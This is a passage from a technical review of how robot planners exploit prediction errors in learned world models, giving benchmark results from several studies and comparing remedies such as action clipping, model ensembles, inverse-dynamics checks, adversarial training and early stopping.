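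The prediction error on held-out recordings was normal because those recordings contained the same mistake. To test whether the mistake caused the failures, the researchers corrected the positions with the simulator and trained the model further. The adversarial rate of CEM fell from 52% to 5%, and the final plan's success rate rose from 39% to 82%. In a separate test on 50 problems, further training raised success to 84% with the corrected positions but only to 42% with the uncorrected ones. This is strong evidence that the incorrect position labels caused the failures.

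It also makes the Wall results less representative. All four combinations with Wall are in the group that needs repair, but only three of the other nine are. The problem isn't confined to Wall's faulty dataset, since the rates are 47% on Reacher and 16–17% on Cube, though the researchers did not trace those failures to a specific error. Errors like the one in the Wall data are also plausible in large robot datasets, which combine recordings from many laboratories. Ordinary validation did not reveal the Wall error, but the search found plans that exploited it.

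### Running the test on another planner

The test needs a way to return to the same starting state and to check whether the goal was reached. It has four steps:

1. Choose about 50 start-and-goal pairs that will not appear in the final evaluation.
2. Run the planner once on each pair with its usual budget, and save the plan after every iteration.
3. Execute every saved plan from the original starting state and record whether it succeeds.
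4. Divide the number of problems that only an earlier plan solved by the number that any plan solved, including the final one.

Tian and colleagues repeated the test on separate problems for ten of the combinations and got the same two groups, with rates above 10% in one and below 8% in the other. Fifty problems still give only a rough estimate. For example, if the planner solves 30 of them at some point and the final plan fails on 5 of those 30, the rate is 17%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 34%.

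The test requires no training or extra planning, so the only added time is for executing the plans. With 30 iterations and 50 problems, that means 1,500 attempts. These take little time in a fast simulator, but on a real arm they would take 25 hours at a minute per attempt, including the time to put the objects back. Executing only every fifth plan would cut this to five hours, but it would miss plans that worked for only a few iterations.

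A low rate doesn't prove that the model is reliable, because it doesn't count planning problems where the search moves toward a model error from the first iteration and never finds a working plan.

### Comparing the planner's choice with a known solution

Jia and colleagues developed a test that covers such cases. They took short segments of demonstrations and used the final frame of each as the goal, so the recorded actions were a known solution. When CEM failed, they scored those actions with the planner's own cost. If the known solution had a lower predicted cost than every candidate they had recorded from CEM, they classified the case as a search failure, because the planner would have picked that solution if it had tried it. Otherwise they classified it as a scoring failure, because the model ranked a failing plan at least as high as a working one. Model exploitation is a type of scoring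 failure.

| Task | World model | Failures of CEM | Search failures | Scoring failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | DINO-WM | 34 | 29 | 5 |
| Push-T | JEPA-WM | 28 | 23 | 5 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | 25 | 19 | 6 |
| MetaWorld | DINO-WM | 67 | 0 | 67 |
| RoboCasa | V-JEPA 2-AC | 10 | 0 | 10 |

On MetaWorld, the cost function separated successful from failed plans with an AUROC of 0.94 when applied to the simulator's images, but only 0.54 when applied to the model's predictions of those images. Within a task, it correctly ranked 98% of pairs of one successful and one failed plan using the simulator's images, but only 25% using the predictions. In all 68 cases where CEM's lowest-cost candidate failed, the true cost was higher than the predicted cost, typically by a factor of 2.3.

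Quadrupling the size of the search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of the 112 MetaWorld tasks, but successes with DINO-WM fell from 45 to 43. Successes with JEPA-WM rose from 27 to 34, which could be chance. On Push-T, where most failures were search failures, the larger search raised successes from 62 to 70 of 96 with DINO-WM and from 68 to 70 with JEPA-WM.

To isolate the model's effect, Jia and colleagues kept the Push-T task the same and made only the model worse by storing its prediction network with fewer bits per number. For DINO-WM, the share of scoring failures rose from 22% at full precision to 80% at 6 bits and 100% at 3 bits. Prediction errors alone can therefore shift a planner's failures from missing good plans to picking bad ones.

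On Wall, 19 of 25 failures were search failures. This seems to contradict Tian and colleagues, but the two tests can classify the same failure differently. CEM can replace a working plan with an adversarial one and still miss a third plan, through the door, that has an even lower predicted cost. The first test would count this as a loss to model error and the second as a search failure. The experiments also used different problems, and Jia and colleagues recorded only CEM's last batch of candidates on Wall.

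Other studies confirm that better predictions would not fix every failure. *IMWM* (2026) replaced a learned model with the environment's true dynamics and kept the same cost and search budget. Success barely improved, and on one task it fell. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) found that on TwoRoom the feature distance used as the cost stops rising with real distance at about 80 units and falls beyond about 120. Moving away from a distant goal can therefore lower the cost even if every prediction is correct. Tian and colleagues' comparison rules out this flaw as the main cause of the decline on Wall, because the true cost, measured with the same features, rose while the predicted cost fell.

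### Does CEM or replanning prevent the problem?

In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) say CEM appears "more robust to model error". They compared predicted and true costs on 50 PointMaze problems with DINO-WM. The gap between the two grew during the search with gradient descent, but there was practically no gap with CEM.

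Tian and colleagues' result for DINO-WM on PointMaze is consistent with this, since CEM lost none of its 50 solved problems there. On Wall, however, CEM lost 52%. CEM may well be safer than gradient descent, as Boney and colleagues also found, but its good result on PointMaze is weak evidence of how it will perform on other tasks.

Replanning is a better defence. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, it raised CEM's success rate from 64% to 70% on Cube and from 77% to 85% on TwoRoom. On Wall, CEM reached 88% after planning a second time. But when replanning is used on Wall, the standard procedure stops each search after 10 iterations, just before the decline begins, so the 88% does not show that replanning helps after a search has run too long.

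How much replanning helps also depends on the horizon. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) compared a planner that never observed the real outcome with one that observed it after every action. Observing the outcome raised success from 23% to 30% when the planner predicted five steps ahead, and from 36% to 52% when it predicted thirty.

Each time the planner replans, the new plan can exploit the same model error. Boney and colleagues argue that replanning can make the problem worse when each search starts from the previous solution, because the plan then goes through more rounds of optimization in total.

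### Evidence from large video models and real robots

Tian and colleagues tested only simulated tasks, most of them simple. In Wall and TwoRoom, for example, a dot moves around a two-dimensional room. As of late 2026, no published study appears to have executed the planner's choice after every iteration with a large video generator or on a real robot, so the adversarial rate in those settings is unknown.

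The closest test of a large model used for search is the RoboCasa experiment, in which V-JEPA 2-AC planned in a simulated kitchen. The cost function separated successful from failed plans with an AUROC of 0.97 when applied to real outcomes, but only 0.38 when applied to the model's predictions, which is worse than guessing. However, the tasks were very easy. CEM solved 80 of 90, and a robot that stood still would have solved 69.

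In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) adapted Ctrl-World, a large video model, to their laboratory using only successful demonstrations of picking up and placing a cup. They then altered the recorded movements, for example by tilting the wrist, and ran the altered versions on a real Franka arm to confirm which failed. For 65 of 71 failures, the model's predicted final image was closer to the recording of the success than to that of the failure.

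This measure somewhat overstates the problem. In a later comparison of 15 failing movements, it counted 13 of the adapted model's predictions as successes, while human judges counted 8. Even by the human count, the model often predicted success for movements that failed, and a search could select such movements. The experiment doesn't show how often a search would select them, because the researchers made the failing movements themselves.

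Xu and colleagues found the same weakness in Cosmos Policy's estimates of success. It gave a value above 0.5 to 79% of the 484 simulated movements that they had confirmed as failures. Its AUROC across failures and successes was 0.497, no better than guessing.

Two papers also report individual cases. In *Embodied Tree of Thoughts* (2025), a video generator predicted that a robot would put an object into a holder, but the real robot failed. In *WoVR* (2026), a video model predicted a successful grasp that failed when executed. The paper warns that such errors give false rewards to a policy trained inside the model.

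Robots that don't search can fail even when the model predicts the outcome correctly. *GreenWAM* (2026), which predicts video and actions together, examined 20 random failures in familiar scenes. In 19 of them, the predicted video correctly showed the failure, such as a block that the gripper never released, but the robot carried out the actions anyway. In altered scenes, 13 of 20 failures came from misreading the scene.

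Slow video models may also have limited the problem so far, because planners have time to compare only a few futures. In the earlier experiments with Cosmos Policy, the planner chose among 4 or 16 candidates. If prediction errors are independent, the plan that scores best among 16 equally good ones looks about 1.8 standard deviations better than it is. With 8,000 candidates, the number V-JEPA 2-AC scored for each action, the difference is about 3.8. Faster video models would let planners compare many more futures, which would make them more likely to pick one that the model has predicted wrongly.

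## Keeping the planner away from the model's errors

Researchers have tried to stop planners from exploiting a model's errors by restricting the search, adding penalties to the planner's objective, retraining the model, and searching less. They have tested most of these remedies only in simulation.

### Limiting the size of each action

The simplest remedy is to clip every sampled action to the range found in the training data. If no recorded move was longer than 5 cm and the search samples a move of 8 cm, the planner shortens it to 5 cm. Clipping takes almost no computation. V-JEPA 2-AC's planner also capped its actions, for a similar reason.

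Tian and colleagues tested clipping with CEM on three tasks, without replanning.

| Task | Adversarial rate | Adversarial rate with clipping | Success | Success with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 52% | 37% | 39% | 52% |
| Cube | 16% | 16% | 64% | 61% |
| TwoRoom | 7% | 1% | 77% | 70% |

The low rate on TwoRoom is misleading because the clipped search found fewer solutions as well as losing fewer. These figures imply that it found a working plan at some iteration for only about 141 of the 200 problems, compared with 165 without clipping.

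Clipping did not reduce the adversarial rate on Cube, possibly because ordinary actions can combine into a sequence that the model mispredicts. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) note in *PRISM* that the Cube recordings come from a script that succeeded every time. In such recordings, the gripper closes around the cube and then rises with it. The recordings may include no case in which the gripper closes 2 cm short of the cube and then rises. The model could predict that the cube rises anyway, and a limit on single actions would not rule out that plan, because closing and raising the gripper are both ordinary actions. The cause of the Cube failures is unknown, so this example is only an illustration.

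*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) applies the limit after the search, by moving the finished plan back to allowed actions. It also adds a second term to the cost function. To compute this term, a decoder estimates the final physical arrangement from the predicted features, and the estimate is compared with the goal. This can help when feature distance is a poor measure of success, but it is less useful when the prediction is wrong, because the decoder relies on the same prediction.

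### Staying near a learned policy

Planners such as IRASim and LeWAM start from a policy's proposals mainly to find good plans sooner. The proposals may also protect against model errors, because they resemble the recordings the model was trained on.

PRISM does this with a small network added to LeWorldModel. The network takes the features of the current image and the goal image, and outputs a suggested value μₚ and a standard deviation σₚ for each number in the plan. PRISM multiplies this bell curve by the planner's usual one, which has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ₀. The search then starts from a bell curve with

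σ² = 1 / (1/σ₀² + 1/σₚ²) and μ = σ²μₚ/σₚ².

Suppose σ₀ is 1 and the network's suggestion is 0.8. If σₚ is 0.5, the search starts around 0.64 with a standard deviation of 0.45. If σₚ is 3, it starts around 0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.95, almost as if there were no suggestion. MPPI then searches from there as usual, so over 30 rounds the plan can still move away from the suggestion.

On four simulated tasks, PRISM raised MPPI's success rate by 11.8 to 35.4 percentage points, with no measurable increase in planning time. PRISM did better with 32 candidates per round than ordinary MPPI did with 128. The search was still necessary, because executing the suggestion without searching succeeded in only 28% of Push-T trials and 7% of Reacher trials, compared with 81% and 60% for PRISM.

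A poor policy removes most of the benefit. When Wang and colleagues replaced the recorded actions in a quarter of the policy's training episodes with random ones, success fell from 85% to 72% on Push-T and from 83% to 53% on Cube, where ordinary MPPI reached 48%. With random actions in every episode, PRISM did about as well as ordinary MPPI, because the policy had learned to output large standard deviations. A policy that was wrong but output small standard deviations could make planning worse.

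PRISM is one of the few remedies tested against ordinary search on real robots. A Franka arm pushed a T-shaped block to its target in 14 of 40 trials with PRISM and 10 of 40 without it. A second arm moved a cube successfully in 18 of 40 trials with PRISM and 12 of 40 without it. Chance could explain both differences, and even the combined difference between 32 successes in 80 trials with PRISM and 22 in 80 without it. Wang and colleagues did not measure adversarial rates, so it is unclear whether PRISM avoids the model's errors or just finds good plans sooner.

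### Penalizing disagreement between models

Engineers can train several world models on the same recordings, starting each from different random weights. The models should agree where there are many recordings and may disagree where there are few. The planner can add this disagreement to the cost:

C̃ = mean(Ĉ₁, …, Ĉ_M) + β · std(Ĉ₁, …, Ĉ_M),

where Ĉ₁ to Ĉ_M are the costs predicted by the M models, std is their standard deviation, and β sets the size of the penalty.

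Suppose three models predict that plan A will leave a cup 2, 2 and 8 cm from its goal, while all three predict 5 cm for plan B. Plan A has the lower mean distance, 4 cm against 5 cm. But if the planner adds β times the standard deviation to the mean, with β = 1, plan A's total is 6.8 cm and plan B's is still 5 cm, so the planner picks B.

Suppose plan C would leave the cup 10 cm away, but all three models predict 1 cm because the recordings contain the same mistake. The disagreement is zero, and the planner picks C. Different starting weights lead to different predictions where the data leave the answer open, but the models may still agree where the data are wrong. Even where data are missing, networks of the same design may make the same prediction. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Verifier*, argue that checks based on a model's own uncertainty, or on disagreement between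 models, often fail in the same situations as the model. These checks tend to work best in well-recorded situations, where they are least useful to the planner.

On Wall, Tian and colleagues combined the released DINO-WM predictor with four retrained ones and penalized plans on which the five disagreed. This raised CEM's success rate from 39% to 61%, so the models disagreed about many of the bad plans. But the method requires training four more predictors and running five predictions for every candidate plan.

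EmbodiedSkills scores each choice by subtracting the standard deviation of three models' scores from their mean, so disagreement among the models lowers the score. Another network then makes a small correction. Wang and colleagues report modest overall gains. On MetaWorld, the method turned 213 failures into successes but also turned 154 successes into failures. On a dial-turning task, success fell from 48% to 18%. All three models learned from the same data, and their agreement was not a reliable sign that a choice was safe.

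### Reading the actions back from the prediction

A planner can also check whether a predicted future matches the actions that were supposed to cause it. Suppose the plan moves the gripper 12 cm, but the world model predicts an image where it has moved only 6 cm. An inverse-dynamics model should infer a 6 cm move from that prediction, and the mismatch with the planned 12 cm suggests that the world model is wrong about this plan.

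Seo, Kim and Kwak (2026) used this idea in ACID, a method that adds the mismatch to the planning cost. Tian and colleagues describe ACID as assuming that two successive states determine the action between them. That assumption fails for models such as DINO-WM and LeWorldModel, which predict one state for every five actions.

The problem appears with just two actions per state. A gripper that moves 1 cm and then 5 cm ends in the same place as one that moves 3 and 3, or 5 and 1. If all three are equally common, a network trained to infer the separate moves minimizes its squared error by predicting 3 and 3. The check would then penalize the plan of 1 and 5 by (1 − 3)² + (5 − 3)² = 8, although nothing is wrong with it. The network can learn to infer the sum instead, because it is 6 in all three cases.

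The round-trip check of Tian and colleagues therefore compares only sums. In a simulated test on TwoRoom, their network inferred the sum of five actions almost perfectly, but its guesses for the separate actions were no better than always guessing the average. The mismatch and the new cost are

r = (1/H) Σₜ ‖g(ẑₜ, ẑₜ₊₁) − s(aₜ)‖² and C̃ = Ĉ + β(σ_C/σ_r) r.

H is the number of five-action blocks in the plan, s(aₜ) is the sum of the planned actions in block t, and g is the inverse-dynamics network applied to the predicted states before and after that block. σ_C and σ_r are the standard deviations of the cost and the mismatch among the current candidates, so their ratio puts the two on the same scale. β is the only setting to choose.

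When the model wrongly scores a bad plan above a good one, the check only has to penalize the bad plan more than the good one, by a margin larger than the difference in their scores. It doesn't have to identify every bad plan with certainty.

The table shows results without replanning. The first seven planners are those that Tian and colleagues had judged in need of repair.

| World model | Task | Search | Success alone | Success with the check |
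|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 39% | 76% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 24% | 55% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 56% | 94% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 71% | 75% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | CEM | 64% | 79% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | MPPI | 62% | 72% |
| LeWorldModel | Reacher | CEM | 37% | 41% |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | CEM | 77% | 81% |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | MPPI | 86% | 80% |
| LeWorldModel | Push-T | CEM | 82% | 81% |
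| JEPA-WM | Push-T | CEM | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM | Push-T | CEM | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 100% | 92% |

With DINO-WM and CEM on Wall, the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 10%, and success came close to the 82% that CEM reached with corrected position labels. The check takes much less compute than an ensemble. Its network took 4.5 minutes to train for Wall and 15 minutes for Cube, and added 0.2% and 3.1% to the planning time, respectively.

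With replanning, there were fewer failures for the check to fix. The check raised success from 70% to 81% on Cube, but only from 85% to 87% on TwoRoom and from 88% to 89% on Wall.

Checking individual actions, as ACID does, also helped without replanning, but less. It raised CEM's success on Wall to 64%. With replanning, it lowered success there from 88% to 76%. Tian and colleagues tested their own version of ACID and note that its designers reported gains on four world models. If a model predicts a new state after every action, the two checks make the same comparison.

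The round-trip check lowered success for five of the six planners that had rarely lost solutions. The largest drop was from 67% to 52%, on Push-T with JEPA-WM. In some tasks, two states may not determine even the sum of the actions between them. In PointMaze, for example, the ball responds to forces, and a force applied early in a block moves it farther than the same force applied late. The check is therefore worth adding only after measuring the adversarial rate and finding it high.

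A longer search can also get past the check. When CEM ran for 60 iterations on Wall instead of 30, success with the check fell from 76% to 65%, though it was only 28% without the check.

Liu, Feng and colleagues raise another objection to this order of steps in *World Action Verifier*. A world model trained on few recordings may predict states unlike any real ones, and the inverse-dynamics network then becomes unreliable too. Liu and colleagues want to find the model's errors so they can collect better data. The problem may be less serious for planning, because a meaningless output from the inverse-dynamics network still counts as a mismatch, but the check could then penalize good plans as well. The simulated tasks above hardly test this, because each comes with thousands of recordings.

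### Retraining the model where the planner goes

Clipping and penalties leave the model's errors in place. Agrawal and colleagues tried to remove these errors by training DINO-WM further in two ways, both aimed at gradient-based planning.

Online world modeling uses the planner to find actions that lead from the start of a recorded episode to its end, executes them in a simulator, and adds the resulting trajectory to the training data. The model therefore trains on actions that the planner produces. This requires a simulator, or a robot that can safely carry out bad plans.

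Adversarial world modeling uses only the existing recordings. For each recorded step, it looks for the small change to the features and the action that increases the model's error most, then trains the model to predict the recorded outcome anyway:

min_θ E [max ‖f_θ(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖²].

f_θ is the world model with weights θ. The recorded features and action are z and a, z′ is the recorded next state, and E is the average over the recordings. The maximum is over changes δ_z and δ_a up to a fixed size. Finding the exact maximum would be slow, so Agrawal and colleagues approximate it with a single gradient step.

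Suppose a recorded move of 5 cm takes a gripper to the 5 cm mark. The model predicts this correctly, but it predicts that a 5.1 cm move will take the gripper to 9 cm. If the goal is at 9 cm, a gradient search can choose the 5.1 cm move because of this error. Adversarial training finds that move and trains the model to predict 5 cm for it, which reduces the error from 3.9 cm to 0.1 cm.

The table gives success rates in simulation on 50 problems per task, with replanning.

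| Task | Gradient search | After online training | After adversarial training | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | Not tested | 76% | 66% |

Adversarial training also helped gradient search match CEM on a rope task and come close to it on a task with loose particles. This is a large practical gain because gradient search needs less than a tenth of CEM's planning time. The extra training requires one or two passes through the recordings, though Agrawal and colleagues used eight data-centre graphics cards for Push-T.

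Online training helped only on PointMaze. Agrawal and colleagues found that it did not reduce the gap between predicted and true costs, and that it left the predicted cost as uneven as before, with many low points where a gradient search can get stuck. Adversarial training smoothed these out. They conclude that adding data alone will not make gradient search work. This is consistent with the gains that Kim and colleagues got from new recordings, because Kim's models had lacked examples of the actions that mattered.

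In tests on Wall, making large changes to the image features during adversarial training lowered success considerably, perhaps because the changed features no longer described the same scene. The published success rates are for gradient search only, so they don't show whether adversarial training would stop CEM from losing solutions.

A model can also have a low prediction error while largely ignoring the action. If the gripper moves only 1 cm between frames, a model that always predicts no movement is off by just 1 cm, but it gives every plan the same score. *AD-WM* (2026) makes this argument and trains the model so that a network can recover the actions from the model's predictions. *Dynamics-Informed Action Learning for Goal-Conditioned Latent Planning* (2026) does something similar, in effect moving the round-trip check into training. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning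 and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) trains the model to compare recorded actions with alternatives, and reports better planning than with LeWorldModel.

### Choosing which actions to record

New recordings are hard to collect on a real robot, so it helps to know which ones would correct the model most. *World Action Verifier* (WAV) looks for actions whose results the model probably mispredicts.

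A generator trained on ordinary video proposes several plausible future states. An inverse-dynamics model infers an action that could lead to each one, and the world model predicts the result of that action. The robot executes the action whose predicted result differs most from the proposed state, and the actual result becomes new training data. Because the world model comes last, its errors can't corrupt the input to the inverse-dynamics model.

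This works only if inferring an action is easier than predicting its result. Liu and colleagues give a reason it often should be. In a scene described by 100 numbers, a two-number action may visibly affect only four of them. The world model has to learn from 102 inputs (the scene and the action), while the inverse-dynamics model can use eight (the four affected numbers before and after the action). Their proof covers only linear systems with random noise.

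Across nine simulated tasks, WAV needed about half as much data as existing methods to reach the same accuracy, and it improved the resulting policies by more than 22%. These results are for policies trained with the world model, so they are only indirect evidence that WAV would prevent a search from exploiting the model's errors.

### Searching less

The simplest way to search less is to stop early. Tian and colleagues used separate problems to choose when to stop CEM. Stopping early raised success from 39% to 56% on Wall and from 64% to 68% on Cube, but made no difference on TwoRoom. The round-trip check did better than early stopping on all three tasks.

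CriticJEPA uses the world model mainly to compare plans that a learned policy has proposed. Liu and colleagues tested why this works better than a long gradient search in AntMaze. They repeatedly reset the simulator to the same state and executed plans optimized for different numbers of gradient steps. The plans' true error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps, but was 22.8 after 30 and 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling, so it went from 8.6 below the true error to 16.7 below.

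They also tested how well the model ranked sets of eight candidate plans from three sources. Picking at random would find the best plan 12.5% of the time.

| Source of the eight plans | Rank correlation with real results | Model picked the best plan | True error of the model's pick | Average underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12.0% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded movements | 0.41 | 27.0% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
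| Learned proposals | 0.28 | 22.0% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

The model ranked recorded movements most accurately, but most of them led somewhere other than the goal. Its rankings of the gradient search's plans were useless, perhaps partly because each plan was already the best result of a search, so their predicted costs differed little. The large underestimate is stronger evidence that the search exploited the model's errors. With only eight candidates, though, learned proposals had a small advantage, with an error of 23.0 against 24.3. In the other test, where the model could choose among 100 proposals, the error fell to 20.2.

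A few gradient steps can still help. CriticJEPA uses them to adjust each proposal, with a penalty for moving far from the original. With one trained model in AntMaze, two steps raised success from 84.0% to 94.7%, and twenty steps gave 90.7%.

CriticJEPA depends on good proposals and good predictions. On Push-T, it raised a two-level model's success rate from 43.3% to 57.3%, but reached only 22.7% with a three-level model that had fewer usable training clips.

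*Beyond Action Prediction* (2026) removes the search. It trains an inverse-dynamics model to output actions from which the world model predicts the recorded next state. Because the planner doesn't compare candidates, it can't choose one because of an error in the world model's prediction, but it also can't reject a bad action. CriticJEPA did much worse in AntMaze when it executed a single proposal instead of comparing several.

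### Matching the remedy to the failure

The best remedy depends on why the planner fails.

| What goes wrong | What to try first | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The plan uses actions larger than any in the recordings | Clip the actions | Ordinary actions combine into a mispredicted sequence |
| An earlier plan works but the final one fails | The round-trip check, or stopping earlier | A longer search gets past the check |
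| Gradient search fails where CEM succeeds | Adversarial world modeling | The effect on CEM is unknown |
| The search rarely finds a working plan | A learned policy's proposals | The policy has never seen the required movement |
| The recordings contain wrong labels | Correct them and train again | Someone has to find the mistake first |
| The recordings lack important actions | Record those actions | The robot has to carry them out safely |
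| The cost is wrong even for real outcomes | Change the cost | None of the remedies above addresses this |

Disagreement between models is most useful when engineers suspect that recordings are missing and have the resources to use several models, but it is a poor choice when the labels may be wrong.

Only a few of these remedies have results from real robots. V-JEPA 2-AC controlled real arms with capped actions, but nobody reported a comparison without the cap. Ranking a policy's proposals with IRASim improved results in real trials, while PRISM's gains were too small to distinguish from chance. Cosmos Policy's planner did better on two real tasks after further training on the robot's attempts, including failures. The studies of the round-trip check, adversarial world modeling, WAV, EmbodiedSkills and CriticJEPA did not test plans on a real robot.
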